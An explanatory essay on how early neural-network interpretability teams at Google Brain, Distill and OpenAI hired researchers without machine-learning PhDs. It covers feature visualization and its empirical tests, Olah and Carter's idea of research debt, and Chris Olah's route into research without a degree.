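# Hiring Without Machine-Learning PhDs in Early Neural Network Interpretability Teams

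## Interpretability teams and hiring requirements in machine learning, 2015–2021

Interpretability is research into what a trained neural network computes internally and how. Between about 2015 and 2021, a small group at Google Brain (Google's machine-learning research group), the online journal *Distill* and the AI company OpenAI developed many of the methods that the field started from. Research jobs at such laboratories normally went to people with a PhD in machine learning. Some members of this group did not have one, and Chris Olah, who led the work at OpenAI, had no university degree. Several of them had a body of public work, much of it articles that explain technical ideas mainly through diagrams or interactive graphics.

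### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a computer program built from layers of many small units called neurons. The image networks of 2015 typically had 10 to 30 layers, according to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). In the networks discussed here, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), usually with a constant added inside the brackets. A training program, not a person, chooses the weights by showing the network millions of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the answers come out right. The finished network may tell one breed of dog from another, but its engineers' only record of how it does so is a very long list of numbers.

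In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a single number that the network computes from its input. This is often the output of one neuron, but it can also be a weighted combination of several neurons in the same layer. In InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied most closely, they found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation, and deeper neurons that respond to dog heads. Many neurons don't respond to a single kind of thing. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find nothing that the three had in common.

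A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Window features excite it when they appear in the upper part of the image patch it covers, and wheel features excite it in the lower part. Someone who knows what the connected neurons respond to can read the weights between them as a small algorithm. Olah and colleagues tested one such reading by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit. The handmade version behaved much like the original.

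In a 2021 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the group relied heavily on feature visualization, which means making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. A program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's output, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. Olah argues that this method separates cause from correlation. If a photograph of a dog on grass activates a neuron, either the dog or the grass could be responsible, whereas everything in the synthetic image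 is there because it raised the output. In an early example, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells from one network, and the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

This method produces pictures, and somebody has to make thousands of them legible. That probably made graphic and interface skills more valuable here than in most machine-learning research, which usually produces a benchmark score.

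### Why so few people worked on this in 2015

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, grants that what he saw at his own workplaces colours his history. The outline is still plausible, because most of a network's weights were also hard to interpret in practice. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers often inspected the weights of a network's first layer and almost never looked at any others. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of an image, so a person can see what they do. Weights in later layers connect neurons to other neurons, so a person has to work out what those neurons represent before interpreting the weights.

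Some researchers were already studying what networks had learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues cited earlier attempts to generate images from networks, and others had reported neurons with recognisable meanings. Skeptics doubted those reports and held that image networks mostly pick up texture and local patterns. The dispute was still open in 2020, when Olah and colleagues described a field that had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah's group wanted to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could refute. They also admitted that interpretability researchers were somewhat anxious that colleagues did not take them seriously.

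Publishing was also difficult. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, complained that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none devoted to explanations and interactive graphics. As a result, they said, much significant work did not count as "real academic contributions", and the people who did it got none of the support academics get. They were announcing a journal meant to fix this, so they had reason to exaggerate the problem.

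Interpretability had so few researchers and no settled methods that a new machine-learning PhD would seldom have covered the work. An employer who insisted on one was selecting for general research training.

### Timeline

- June 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues published their images on Google's research blog. Google soon released the code as DeepDream, the name by which most people know the pictures. Olah was a software engineering intern at the time.
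- March 2017: Shan Carter and Olah, both then at Google Brain, announced *Distill*. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research were among the partners. Later that year the journal carried an article that used the DeepDream techniques to show what individual neurons respond to, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recount.
- 2018: Olah moved to OpenAI and founded its interpretability team, the Clarity team. He had just announced the move when Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, published an interview with two machine-learning engineers that November.
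- March 2020: the Clarity team published *Zoom In*, the opening essay of a series in *Distill* called Circuits.
- December 2020 to 2021: Olah left OpenAI and helped to start Anthropic, where he and his colleagues turned from image networks to language models.
- July 2021: Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, its volunteer editors being burnt out and no longer convinced that a journal was the right form.

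### What laboratories asked for

Industrial laboratories had two main research roles in these years, research scientist and research engineer. Catherine Olsson, then a research software engineer at Google Brain, told Wiblin and Harris that scientists had more experience of choosing questions and leading projects, while engineers concentrated on implementation, for example by making an experiment run at a larger scale or writing code that used less memory. Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine-learning researcher's daily work was the same as an engineer's: building models, running experiments and fixing bugs. Scientists were also expected to know the literature thoroughly and to come up with new directions. Olsson thought that a person's title was often only a rough guide to their strengths when they joined.

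Entry requirements for research scientists and research engineers differed more than their work did. Jan Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, described the norm in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said that a research job usually required a PhD, and that his team wanted more people with a "machine learning PhD or equivalent experience". Research engineers did not strictly need a PhD, but they had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research.

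Leike advised would-be scientists to study computer science and mathematics, take the harder courses, and try to publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, to prove they could do research. For the PhD itself, he recommended a supervisor with time to spare, who need not be famous. He had followed much the same path himself, with a master's degree in computer science, a machine-learning PhD in Australia and about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. DeepMind's interviews usually included a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning, even for candidates with doctorates.

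He allowed exceptions, including the Google Brain Residency, a training post inside the laboratory, and starting a PhD but leaving midway for an industrial job. He said that the research skills that usually came with a PhD mattered, and that the PhD itself was "not actually the thing we care about". His signs that someone would suit research included having ideas, reading the literature, carrying a project through, and explaining new ideas clearly to people who do not yet understand them. But he said that people who tried early on to be independent researchers in AI safety tended not to be very successful.

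This is one man's account of one laboratory, and he gave no figures, but it fits what others assumed. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Olsson and Ziegler eight months later, he said that the route into these jobs through a finished PhD was already clear, but that people were much less sure how to get useful research roles without one.

In late 2018, OpenAI's safety team had about six people and had just advertised for a general software engineer, with no machine-learning experience required. Ziegler had spent about six weeks preparing for his OpenAI interview. He read one or two papers a day from a list of about fifty on deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and rebuilt a handful of them in code. Olsson had contacted Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from university, and then did a trial task for the company in her afternoons and evenings. When asked why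 OpenAI had wanted them, Ziegler credited his interviews, Olsson credited her technical ability and readiness to jump into something new, and neither mentioned public writing.

### Three meanings of "credential-light"

A credential here means a university degree, especially a PhD in machine learning. Credential-light hiring means hiring for research work without requiring a machine-learning PhD. The term can cover people in very different situations.

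Some credential-light hires have a PhD in another field. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that logic was probably the right doctorate for the highly mathematical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. A logician hired for such work is credential-light by the definition above, having no machine-learning PhD, but the employer still wanted a doctorate, and the logician has had years of supervised research. Such a hire is therefore not evidence that laboratories would accept a portfolio in place of a PhD.

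Others have no PhD of any kind. Ziegler went on leave from a machine-learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and later joined OpenAI in an engineering post. He had a computer science degree from MIT and undergraduate research strong enough to get him into Stanford. According to Leike, such a post did not strictly require a PhD, so Ziegler's hiring was within the norm. Olah's hiring was a rare exception, and treating Ziegler's as a second example would wrongly suggest a trend.

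Olah had no degree at all, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. By March 2017 Google Brain nevertheless listed him as a research scientist, a post that usually required a PhD. Most of the "people without PhDs" hired by the early interpretability teams could have had a bachelor's or master's degree, or a doctorate in physics, so the phrase may mislead readers into thinking that several of them had no degree, like Olah. The text below therefore always specifies whether someone lacked a PhD in machine learning, any PhD, or any degree.

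It is unclear whether public writing and visual explanations replaced the credential, and for how many people. Leike's phrase "or equivalent experience" allowed for this but didn't define what would count as equivalent. Olah believes that his early contributions depended on a rare combination of skills. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. After four years, Distill's editors came to think that the more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that the conservative ones remained unmoved. If they were right, whether such work could replace the credential depended a good deal on who was hiring.

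A hire may also have other explanations, such as a degree in another subject, a strong interview, or a senior researcher willing to vouch for the person. A convincing case that public work led to a hire needs a person with a documented education who got a research post, public work that came before the offer, and some sign that the employer relied on it. The education of several people in these teams is not on record, so their entries have to read "not documented" and they cannot be counted on either side.

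## What a visual explanation shows about its author

Olah told 80,000 Hours that a good explanation combines a clear way of thinking about the topic with good execution. He had little advice on the first, except that he stays annoyed with his own understanding of a subject until it feels nice. Execution involves more ordinary skills. The author has to choose how to represent the idea, limit how much the reader must remember, draw the diagrams and, if the article is interactive, program them. A finished article is evidence that the people who made it had these abilities between them, but not always that any one person had them all.

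### From an idea to a diagram

*Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), a tutorial on Olah's blog, uses only still diagrams. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network for sequences such as text, which reads one item at a time and carries information forward. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997, so Olah was explaining other people's idea. He admits that LSTMs look intimidating as a set of equations. The central one is:

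Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

Cₜ₋₁ is a list of numbers, the network's memory before it reads the new item, and Cₜ is its memory afterwards. C̃ₜ is a list of candidate new values. The network also calculates fₜ and iₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The old number stays the same where f is 1 and i is 0, and the candidate replaces it where f is 0 and i is 1.

Olah drew the memory as a straight horizontal line along the top of the diagram, with the multiplication and the addition as two points on it, and compared the line to a conveyor belt. The diagram makes it easy to see that information travels along unaltered unless the network changes it, which is hard to see in the equation. Olah had to know which part of the LSTM mattered most to draw it this way, so the diagram is evidence of understanding as well as drawing skill.

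Olah also has a theory about why experts often write explanations that nobody can follow. They have memorised the terms, so rereading their own text doesn't strain their working memory, and they already know why the subject is worth the trouble. He thinks they respond to complaints by adding detail, which makes the text even harder. Olah, who says he is no psychologist, assumes that a reader can hold about seven things in mind at once. His remedies include diagrams, notes on equations, reminders in the margin, and leaving out unnecessary terms.

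The tutorial follows most of this advice. Olah first explains the notation, in which lines carry lists of numbers, pink circles represent arithmetic and yellow boxes represent learned layers. He then explains one diagram step by step, returning to the example of a network that must remember the gender of a sentence's subject to choose the right pronoun.

He had help with the explanation. Before writing the post, he practised it in two seminar series he taught. He thanks several Google colleagues for feedback, and Kyunghyun Cho, whose variant of the LSTM appears in the tutorial, for correspondence about the diagrams.

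### *Feature Visualization*, taken apart

A larger example is *Feature Visualization*, a *Distill* article of November 2017 on making images that activate a chosen part of a network. In it, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) both explained and improved the method, using GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. According to Google Research's short announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), the network's successive layers detect edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

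Without constraints, the basic method fails because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle that still activates the neuron strongly. Researchers had been trying remedies for years, and the three authors ordered ten earlier works, some their own, by how strongly each one forces the image to look natural. The range runs from using no constraint to searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron, instead of generating an image.

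Three groups of remedies lie between these ends:

- Penalising fine detail removes the speckle but also weakens real edges.
- Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes.
- Adding a second model that has learned what real images look like gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details came from the network under study and which from the second model.

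Drawing that line required knowing the literature well. It also reduced a list of tricks to one trade-off: the more natural the image, the greater the risk that it contains something the neuron doesn't respond to.

The main technical contribution was a different way of describing the image to the program. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves, from coarse to fine, that add up to the image (its Fourier representation), rather than adjusting pixels. It scales the waves so that they all start with equal influence. Mordvintsev had already found that evening out the frequencies changed the pictures radically. Olah recognised this as ordinary step-by-step optimization in a different coordinate system, and the two then tried other systems. Here, looking for a clearer description led to new research. Mordvintsev and Olah also published their settings. A typical image took 2,560 steps, and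 at each step the program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The article also shows how a single picture can mislead. For one neuron, the plain method produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The authors then made several images at once and had the program maximise

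(how strongly the images activate the neuron) − (how similar the images are to each other).

The program measured similarity by recording which pairs of features in the layer were active in the same places in each image, then comparing the records. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The authors checked this against photographs that activated the neuron, one of which showed a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

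A closing statement lists who did what. Olah drafted most of the text and made the first version of most of the interactive diagrams. Ludwig Schubert made several others, refined the rest and built an appendix that shows every channel of the network (a channel is one neuron's set of weights applied at every position in the image). Mordvintsev wrote the code for all the experiments and introduced the idea of forcing the images to differ from one another. Carter gave feedback on the design. A reader who saw only the author list might have credited any of the three with all of these abilities.

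### Interfaces as research instruments

This group needed interactive graphics to get its results, whereas researchers in most fields use them to present results they already have. Olah told 80,000 Hours that scientists are drawn to summary statistics, which are easy to work with and plot, and that people who build interactive tools explore their data differently. An average over thousands of neurons could not have revealed that one of them responds to fur. Anyone who could build a tool for finding this could also run the experiment, which required looking at the images side by side, forming a guess, changing what the program was maximising and looking again.

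The journal Distill made a broader claim, that new notations and visualizations lead to new discoveries. Its example was an interactive page where readers could develop an intuition for t-SNE, a technique for drawing complicated data as a simple map. Distill was promoting itself, and giving readers an intuition for a technique is not yet a discovery. The fur neuron and the change of coordinates are better evidence for the claim, though modest.

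The tools also let outsiders check some of the work. Olah and Satyanarayan released Lucid, the code library used to make the pictures, along with notebooks that let readers regenerate the images from their 2018 article by pressing a button. Readers could then confirm that the pictures came from the network, but not that the authors had interpreted them correctly.

### Research debt and the cost of understanding

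Olah's case for spending so much effort on explanation rests on an idea he set out in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that Carter illustrated. Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain, and argue that much of the climb is unnecessary. They use "research debt" to mean the effort readers must spend because a field's ideas are badly explained or unfinished. The term copies "technical debt", programmers' name for the extra work that hurried code causes later. Poor notation, clumsy definitions and ideas that nobody has fully developed all add to the debt.

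An author who puts more effort into explaining an idea can reduce the effort every reader needs to understand it. Olah and Carter estimated that an average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total. The LSTM tutorial has had several million readers. Olah thinks the value of an explanation rises sharply once it is better than every alternative, because it then attracts far more readers and also serves each one better.

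A footnote applies the same reasoning to a group of researchers who all try to understand each other. Suppose each of n researchers spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's. Each person then spends a + b(n − 1) hours, and the group spends

a·n + b·n(n − 1).

The first term grows in proportion to the size of the group. The second grows roughly with the square of that size, so doubling a large group makes the total effort of understanding about four times as great. The table uses invented numbers. People in the "hasty" field spend 20 hours on each explanation, and readers need two hours to understand it. In the "careful" field, these figures are 60 hours and one hour.

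| Researchers | Hasty (a = 20, b = 2) | Careful (a = 60, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,900 hours | 5,450 hours |
| 200 | 83,600 hours | 51,800 hours |

With these numbers, the extra care saves time overall once the field has more than 41 people. It saves about 8% of the total time in a field of 50 and about 38% in a field of 200. If each person can spare 400 hours, everyone can follow everyone else's work in a field of up to 191 people when they explain their work hastily, or up to 341 when they explain it carefully. Olah and Carter expect people in a field larger than its limit to protect themselves by specialising, so that the field breaks up.

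The model leaves a lot out. Researchers don't read all their colleagues' papers, and tripling the effort may not halve the reading time. The benefit also goes to people other than the author. A single careful author in the group of 50 spends 40 extra hours and saves the other 49 members one hour each, but still has to struggle through everyone else's hasty papers.

Olah and Carter give a similar reason for the shortage of good explanations. They think most researchers can't justify taking time away from new results, and doubt that many write obscurely on purpose. By 2021 Olah put more weight on the difficulty of the work. He told 80,000 Hours that even if institutions treated a tutorial like a typical paper, few people would write one that took five times the effort, and that those who did such work had a strong motivation of their own. A good explanation from these years is therefore some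 evidence of its author's persistence, since the author could expect little career reward.

Olah and Carter also reject the idea that less expert people could do the explaining. They argue that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. The conveyor belt and the change of coordinates support this claim, although both examples come from Olah's own work. If the claim is right, explaining a hard idea clearly is a demanding test of whether the author understands it.

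### Machine learning and drawing

Olah uses the economics term "Pareto frontier" to explain how his combination of machine learning and drawing could matter more than excellence in either. A person is on this frontier if nobody else matches or beats them in every relevant skill at once, which is possible without being the best at any of them.

Some invented numbers show why this is easier than it sounds. If one in 20 of 10,000 researchers is good at explaining machine learning, one in 20 is good at drawing, and the two skills are unrelated, about 25 people have both. Joining those 25 requires being in the top 5% in each skill, while being among the best 25 at machine learning alone requires outranking 99.75% of the field. If one in 20 can also program interactive graphics, only one or two people have all three skills.

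Olah adds that universities and employers have systems for producing people with the standard skills, so competition in those skills is fierce, while few people train for an unusual combination. But most combinations are useless, and choosing a good one takes judgement. He also distinguishes his illustrations from interdisciplinary work because they were a contribution to machine learning, for machine-learning researchers.

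Two people can supply the two skills, as when Carter illustrated *Research Debt*, and three people built *Feature Visualization*. A partnership works less well when the drawing and the understanding depend on each other, as they did with the conveyor belt, because the person who draws has to know what can safely be left out. The advantage of having both skills was also temporary, as Olah acknowledged when he said "for a while". He was reasoning back from a career that went well, and people whose combination of skills nobody wanted don't get interviewed about it.

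### What an article leaves open

Olah divides research ability into technique and taste, where taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. A tutorial shows little taste, because it usually explains an idea already known to be useful. LSTMs, for example, were in wide use by the time Olah explained them. An original article such as *Feature Visualization* shows more, but it reflects only one choice, and readers never see the projects that its authors dropped. Olah says taste is slow to develop because a researcher has to finish a project to find out whether it was a good idea. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a list of problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten.

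Technical skill in machine learning includes training models and managing work spread across many computers. *Feature Visualization* gave employers little evidence of either, since its authors studied an existing network and made their images with comparatively small calculations. An employer also may not be able to tell how much of a carefully edited paper's clarity came from an editor.

A clear article can still be wrong. In "Feature Visualization", Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that synthetic images separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The article had three anonymous reviewers and attractive pictures, but no experiment testing whether people who saw the pictures could predict what the network would do.

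### Tests of feature visualization

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran that experiment at the University of Tübingen and reported it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw a set of images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and a set that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. The reference images were either synthetic, made by the 2017 method, or ordinary photographs, which the team included as a simple baseline.

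In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more, and experts did no better than lay people. Hand-picked channels gave slightly but not significantly better results than random ones, although critics had suspected that published visualizations looked good because researchers had picked the best ones.

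The synthetic images helped, though less than the much simpler method of showing photographs. The photographs had an advantage because the test items were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied, reasonably, that researchers mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. They also warned that they had made the task as easy as possible by using the photographs that produced the most extreme activations.

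*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested a claim used to justify these synthetic images, that they show people what causes a channel to respond. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square patch covering a different part, and had to say which copy still activated the channel more. Someone who knew what caused the response should have been able to tell. The experiment compared five conditions with 323 crowd workers. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess which part of a photograph mattered. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 67% of the time, and those who saw other kinds of reference image were right 66% to 67% of the time. Feature visualizations therefore had no measurable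 advantage over the other reference images.

Both studies used a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-photograph test to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs with somewhat less extreme activations. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell close to chance. Knowing what activates a neuron most strongly evidently does little to help people predict its response to other images.

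Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that, in ordinary networks, synthetic images pass through largely different units from natural images of the same thing, so a visualization may reveal little about how the network handles a photograph. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. The paper proves that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only when researchers already know a great deal about the network. Geirhos and colleagues still consider it useful for studying what the parts of a network do.

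The 2017 recipe also stopped working on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported that it filled the images with fine noise no matter how many shifts and rotations they added. Their replacement builds directly on the 2017 article's main technical idea. It still describes the image as waves but fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs, so the program adjusts only how the waves line up.

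Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had acknowledged some of these weaknesses. They wrote that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself, and they used photographs to check their guess about the fur neuron. They also doubted whether single neurons were the right units to study, because some respond to unrelated things. Many researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models give as sparse a description as those features do. The doubt about single neurons was reasonable in 2017, and whether they are the right units is still unsettled.

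*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also found a fault in the two-photograph test. The study repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, probably because the weakly activating images let them rule out the wrong answer. The earlier percentages are therefore probably too high. The ranking of photographs above synthetic images is probably more reliable because both conditions used the same task, although photographs may also have made it easier to rule out an answer.

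Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with harder tasks. Participants had to click on the part of a new image where a feature was active, or describe the feature in their own words. They saw a synthetic image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results don't isolate the value of feature visualization. The synthetic images came from Fel and colleagues' method, so researchers were still using them alongside photographs in 2026.

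The study compared six networks using 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the best network scored 86 and the worst, DINOv2, scored 71. People's descriptions of the same feature also agreed least for DINOv2, yet participants were more confident about its features than about those of any other network. A reader who feels sure they understand a neuron from its pictures may therefore be wrong.

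## Chris Olah's way into research without a degree

Olah is the best-documented example of someone who got a research post at one of these laboratories without any degree. Most of the detail comes from the account he gave to 80,000 Hours in 2021, after he had become a successful researcher. The dates and acknowledgements on his blog posts provide a partial check. His most popular writing appeared too late to have got him the job at Google. His earlier writing may have helped, but he also had a prize, a mentor and a senior engineer willing to take him on.

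### Leaving university

While in high school, Olah joined HackLab, a shared technology workshop in Toronto. Around the time of the city's G20 summit in June 2010, another member was recording where temporary security cameras went up. Police raided the man's house and mistook his hobby chemistry supplies for explosives. Olah knew him only slightly but began attending his bail hearings and taking notes because, as a first-year student, he had more free time than most of the man's friends. Although the adults in his life had pressed him hard not to get involved, he took time off university the following year to attend the trial, which ended in acquittal on all charges.

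The introduction to the interview says he dropped out in 2009, which can't be right, because the summit had not yet happened. It also dates the founding of *Distill* to 2018, a year too late.

Olah doubts that he made much difference to the case. He thinks the most useful thing he did was transcribe a police interrogation and put it online, so the lawyers could click a line and jump to that point in the video.

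### The Thiel Fellowship

Olah filled the long lulls in the case by designing 3D printers and then writing free design software for them with a friend. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gives these fellows, all under 20 when chosen, $100,000 over two years, plus mentoring, to work on their own projects instead of studying. Thiel chose the first class from 400 applications, according to GOOD's *Will PayPal Billionaire Peter Thiel's Team of College Dropouts Change Learning*.

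The money gave Olah two years to work on whatever he liked. He thinks the approval mattered even more, because the adults who had opposed his plans "totally came around" once somebody gave him $100,000. He also told people he could still go back to university afterwards, which made the decision sound less drastic.

Olah had no degree, but he had a selective award that strangers recognised. Some of the other fellows had strong academic records. Four fellows spoke at the Singularity Summit, a technology conference, in 2012. According to the transcript, *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012), one of them had entered MIT at 14 and another had two degrees from Carnegie Mellon by the age of 20.

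Olah used his own few minutes there to explain a piece of mathematics. An ordinary derivative, f′(t), measures how fast a quantity is growing by addition. He argued that people who study exponential growth would do better to ask what they must multiply by, which is the multiplicative derivative:

f*(t) = exp(f′(t) / f(t))

For bacteria that double every hour, the multiplier is always 2, while the ordinary derivative keeps rising. If a nearby radiator makes the bacteria breed faster at certain hours, the multiplier rises and falls with the temperature. Olah admitted that the idea predicts nothing new and that ordinary calculus can do the same job with more effort, but it made the problem easier to think about. He was already explaining ideas this way before he worked on machine learning.

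### Michael Nielsen's mentoring

About a year into the fellowship, Olah moved from 3D printing to machine learning. His main collaborator had dropped out. Dario Amodei, a friend who was then a graduate student, had also introduced him to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Over dinner, Karnofsky told Olah that the printing project didn't seem valuable but was a good way to develop skills. Olah was miffed for some time but later grateful for the comment.

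The third reason was Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing pioneer whom Olah knew in Toronto. Nielsen was planning a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise for it, soon after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. He writes in the acknowledgements of the finished book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that it grew out of notes for an online study group, and he lists Olah among the participants.

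The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Michael Nielsen* that Olah credits Nielsen's textbook with getting him into the field. Olah says Nielsen also treated him like one of his own graduate students for six months or a year, which helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. Very few of the textbook's readers can get that kind of attention from its author.

Nielsen also influenced the kind of work for which Olah became known. In *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), a blog post with interactive graphics, Olah says Nielsen persuaded him to think seriously about interactive visualizations for understanding neural networks. Because some of Olah's writing came out of Nielsen's mentoring, it is hard to treat the two as separate causes of Olah's success.

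### A week on one email

Olah then began writing to laboratories to ask if he could visit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, had put out a call for PhD students, and Olah spent about a week on an email asking to be considered. He won a place despite having no undergraduate degree, but turned it down. He doesn't say why, though he was also visiting research groups and giving talks at the time.

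Bengio had invited applications, so this wasn't quite a cold email. It still shows that an academic could make an exception to a formal entry requirement, at least in this field at the time. It also weakens the idea that industrial labs were open to Olah but universities weren't.

Olah now receives many such emails and considers 99% of them terrible. Some senders want help with homework or ask questions they could answer with a minute's searching. A polite message asking for half an hour's advice on getting into machine learning is also unlikely to get a reply. The emails that work refer to particular papers, ask thoughtful questions about them and connect the sender's interests with the recipient's. Olah's most effective emails were often only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the recipient's papers before writing.

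Olah says it isn't very hard to send the best email he receives in a given week. He recommends choosing someone whose work the sender would be excited to join, preferably someone a little less famous, and taking particular care over the opening if the email is long. The advice makes sense because this preparation is hard to fake and impossible to repeat for a hundred recipients, so a researcher can learn something from the email before looking at the sender's education.

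### Jeff Dean's offer

One of the talks was at Google, where Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered Olah an internship. Google Brain had only about 30 people at the time. The internship had begun by October 2014, when Olah named Dean as his host in "Visualizing MNIST", and it lasted two years.

Olah did some work on generative models (networks that produce data, such as images) and made a very minor contribution to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. He spent most of his time trying to understand what was going on inside neural networks, often by writing blog posts about them. Many of his attempts failed. He had few competitors, and his colleagues had time to teach him.

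A long internship also suited Google. Dean could offer one without committing the company to a permanent researcher with no degree, and by the end the group had watched Olah work for two years, which is much better evidence about a researcher than a degree or a blog. Google then hired him full-time when he was about 23.

The route remained difficult for other people. Eric Jang, a Google researcher without a PhD, wrote in *Free Office Hours for Non-Traditional ML Researchers* (2020) that becoming a researcher at Google without one was possible but not very easy. One of the two main ways he named was a residency programme, which let people apply for the sort of training Olah had got through Dean.

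Senior support also mattered when Olah left Google. After a few years there, he wanted to build a group around his own approach to interpretability and share its work publicly while it was still in progress. He discussed this at length with Dean and his manager, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. In 2018 he moved to OpenAI to found the Clarity team.

### Did the writing get him hired?

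The dates rule out the simplest version of the story, in which Olah wrote famous tutorials and a laboratory then hired him.

| Date | Public work | Olah's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Talk on multiplicative calculus | Thiel fellow |
| April 2014 | "Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology" | Already in touch with Nielsen and Bengio |
| October 2014 | "Visualizing MNIST" | Google intern |
| June 2015 | First DeepDream images | Google intern |
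| August 2015 | "Understanding LSTM Networks" | Google intern |
| March 2017 | Launch of *Distill* | Google research scientist |

The LSTM tutorial, his most widely read piece, appeared at least ten months after he joined Google as an intern. It could have helped him get the full-time job, but not the internship.

A better candidate is *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), which Olah posted about six months before the first record of him at Google. Dean or his colleagues could have read it before making the offer. But even this post can't be how Olah met his first supporters, because in it he thanks Nielsen, Bengio and Amodei for their comments and encouragement.

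The post contains original research. Olah considers layers that compute tanh(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is a smooth function that squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. He proves that if such a layer has as many outputs as inputs and W can be inverted, the layer can stretch and bend the space of inputs but cannot cut or fold it.

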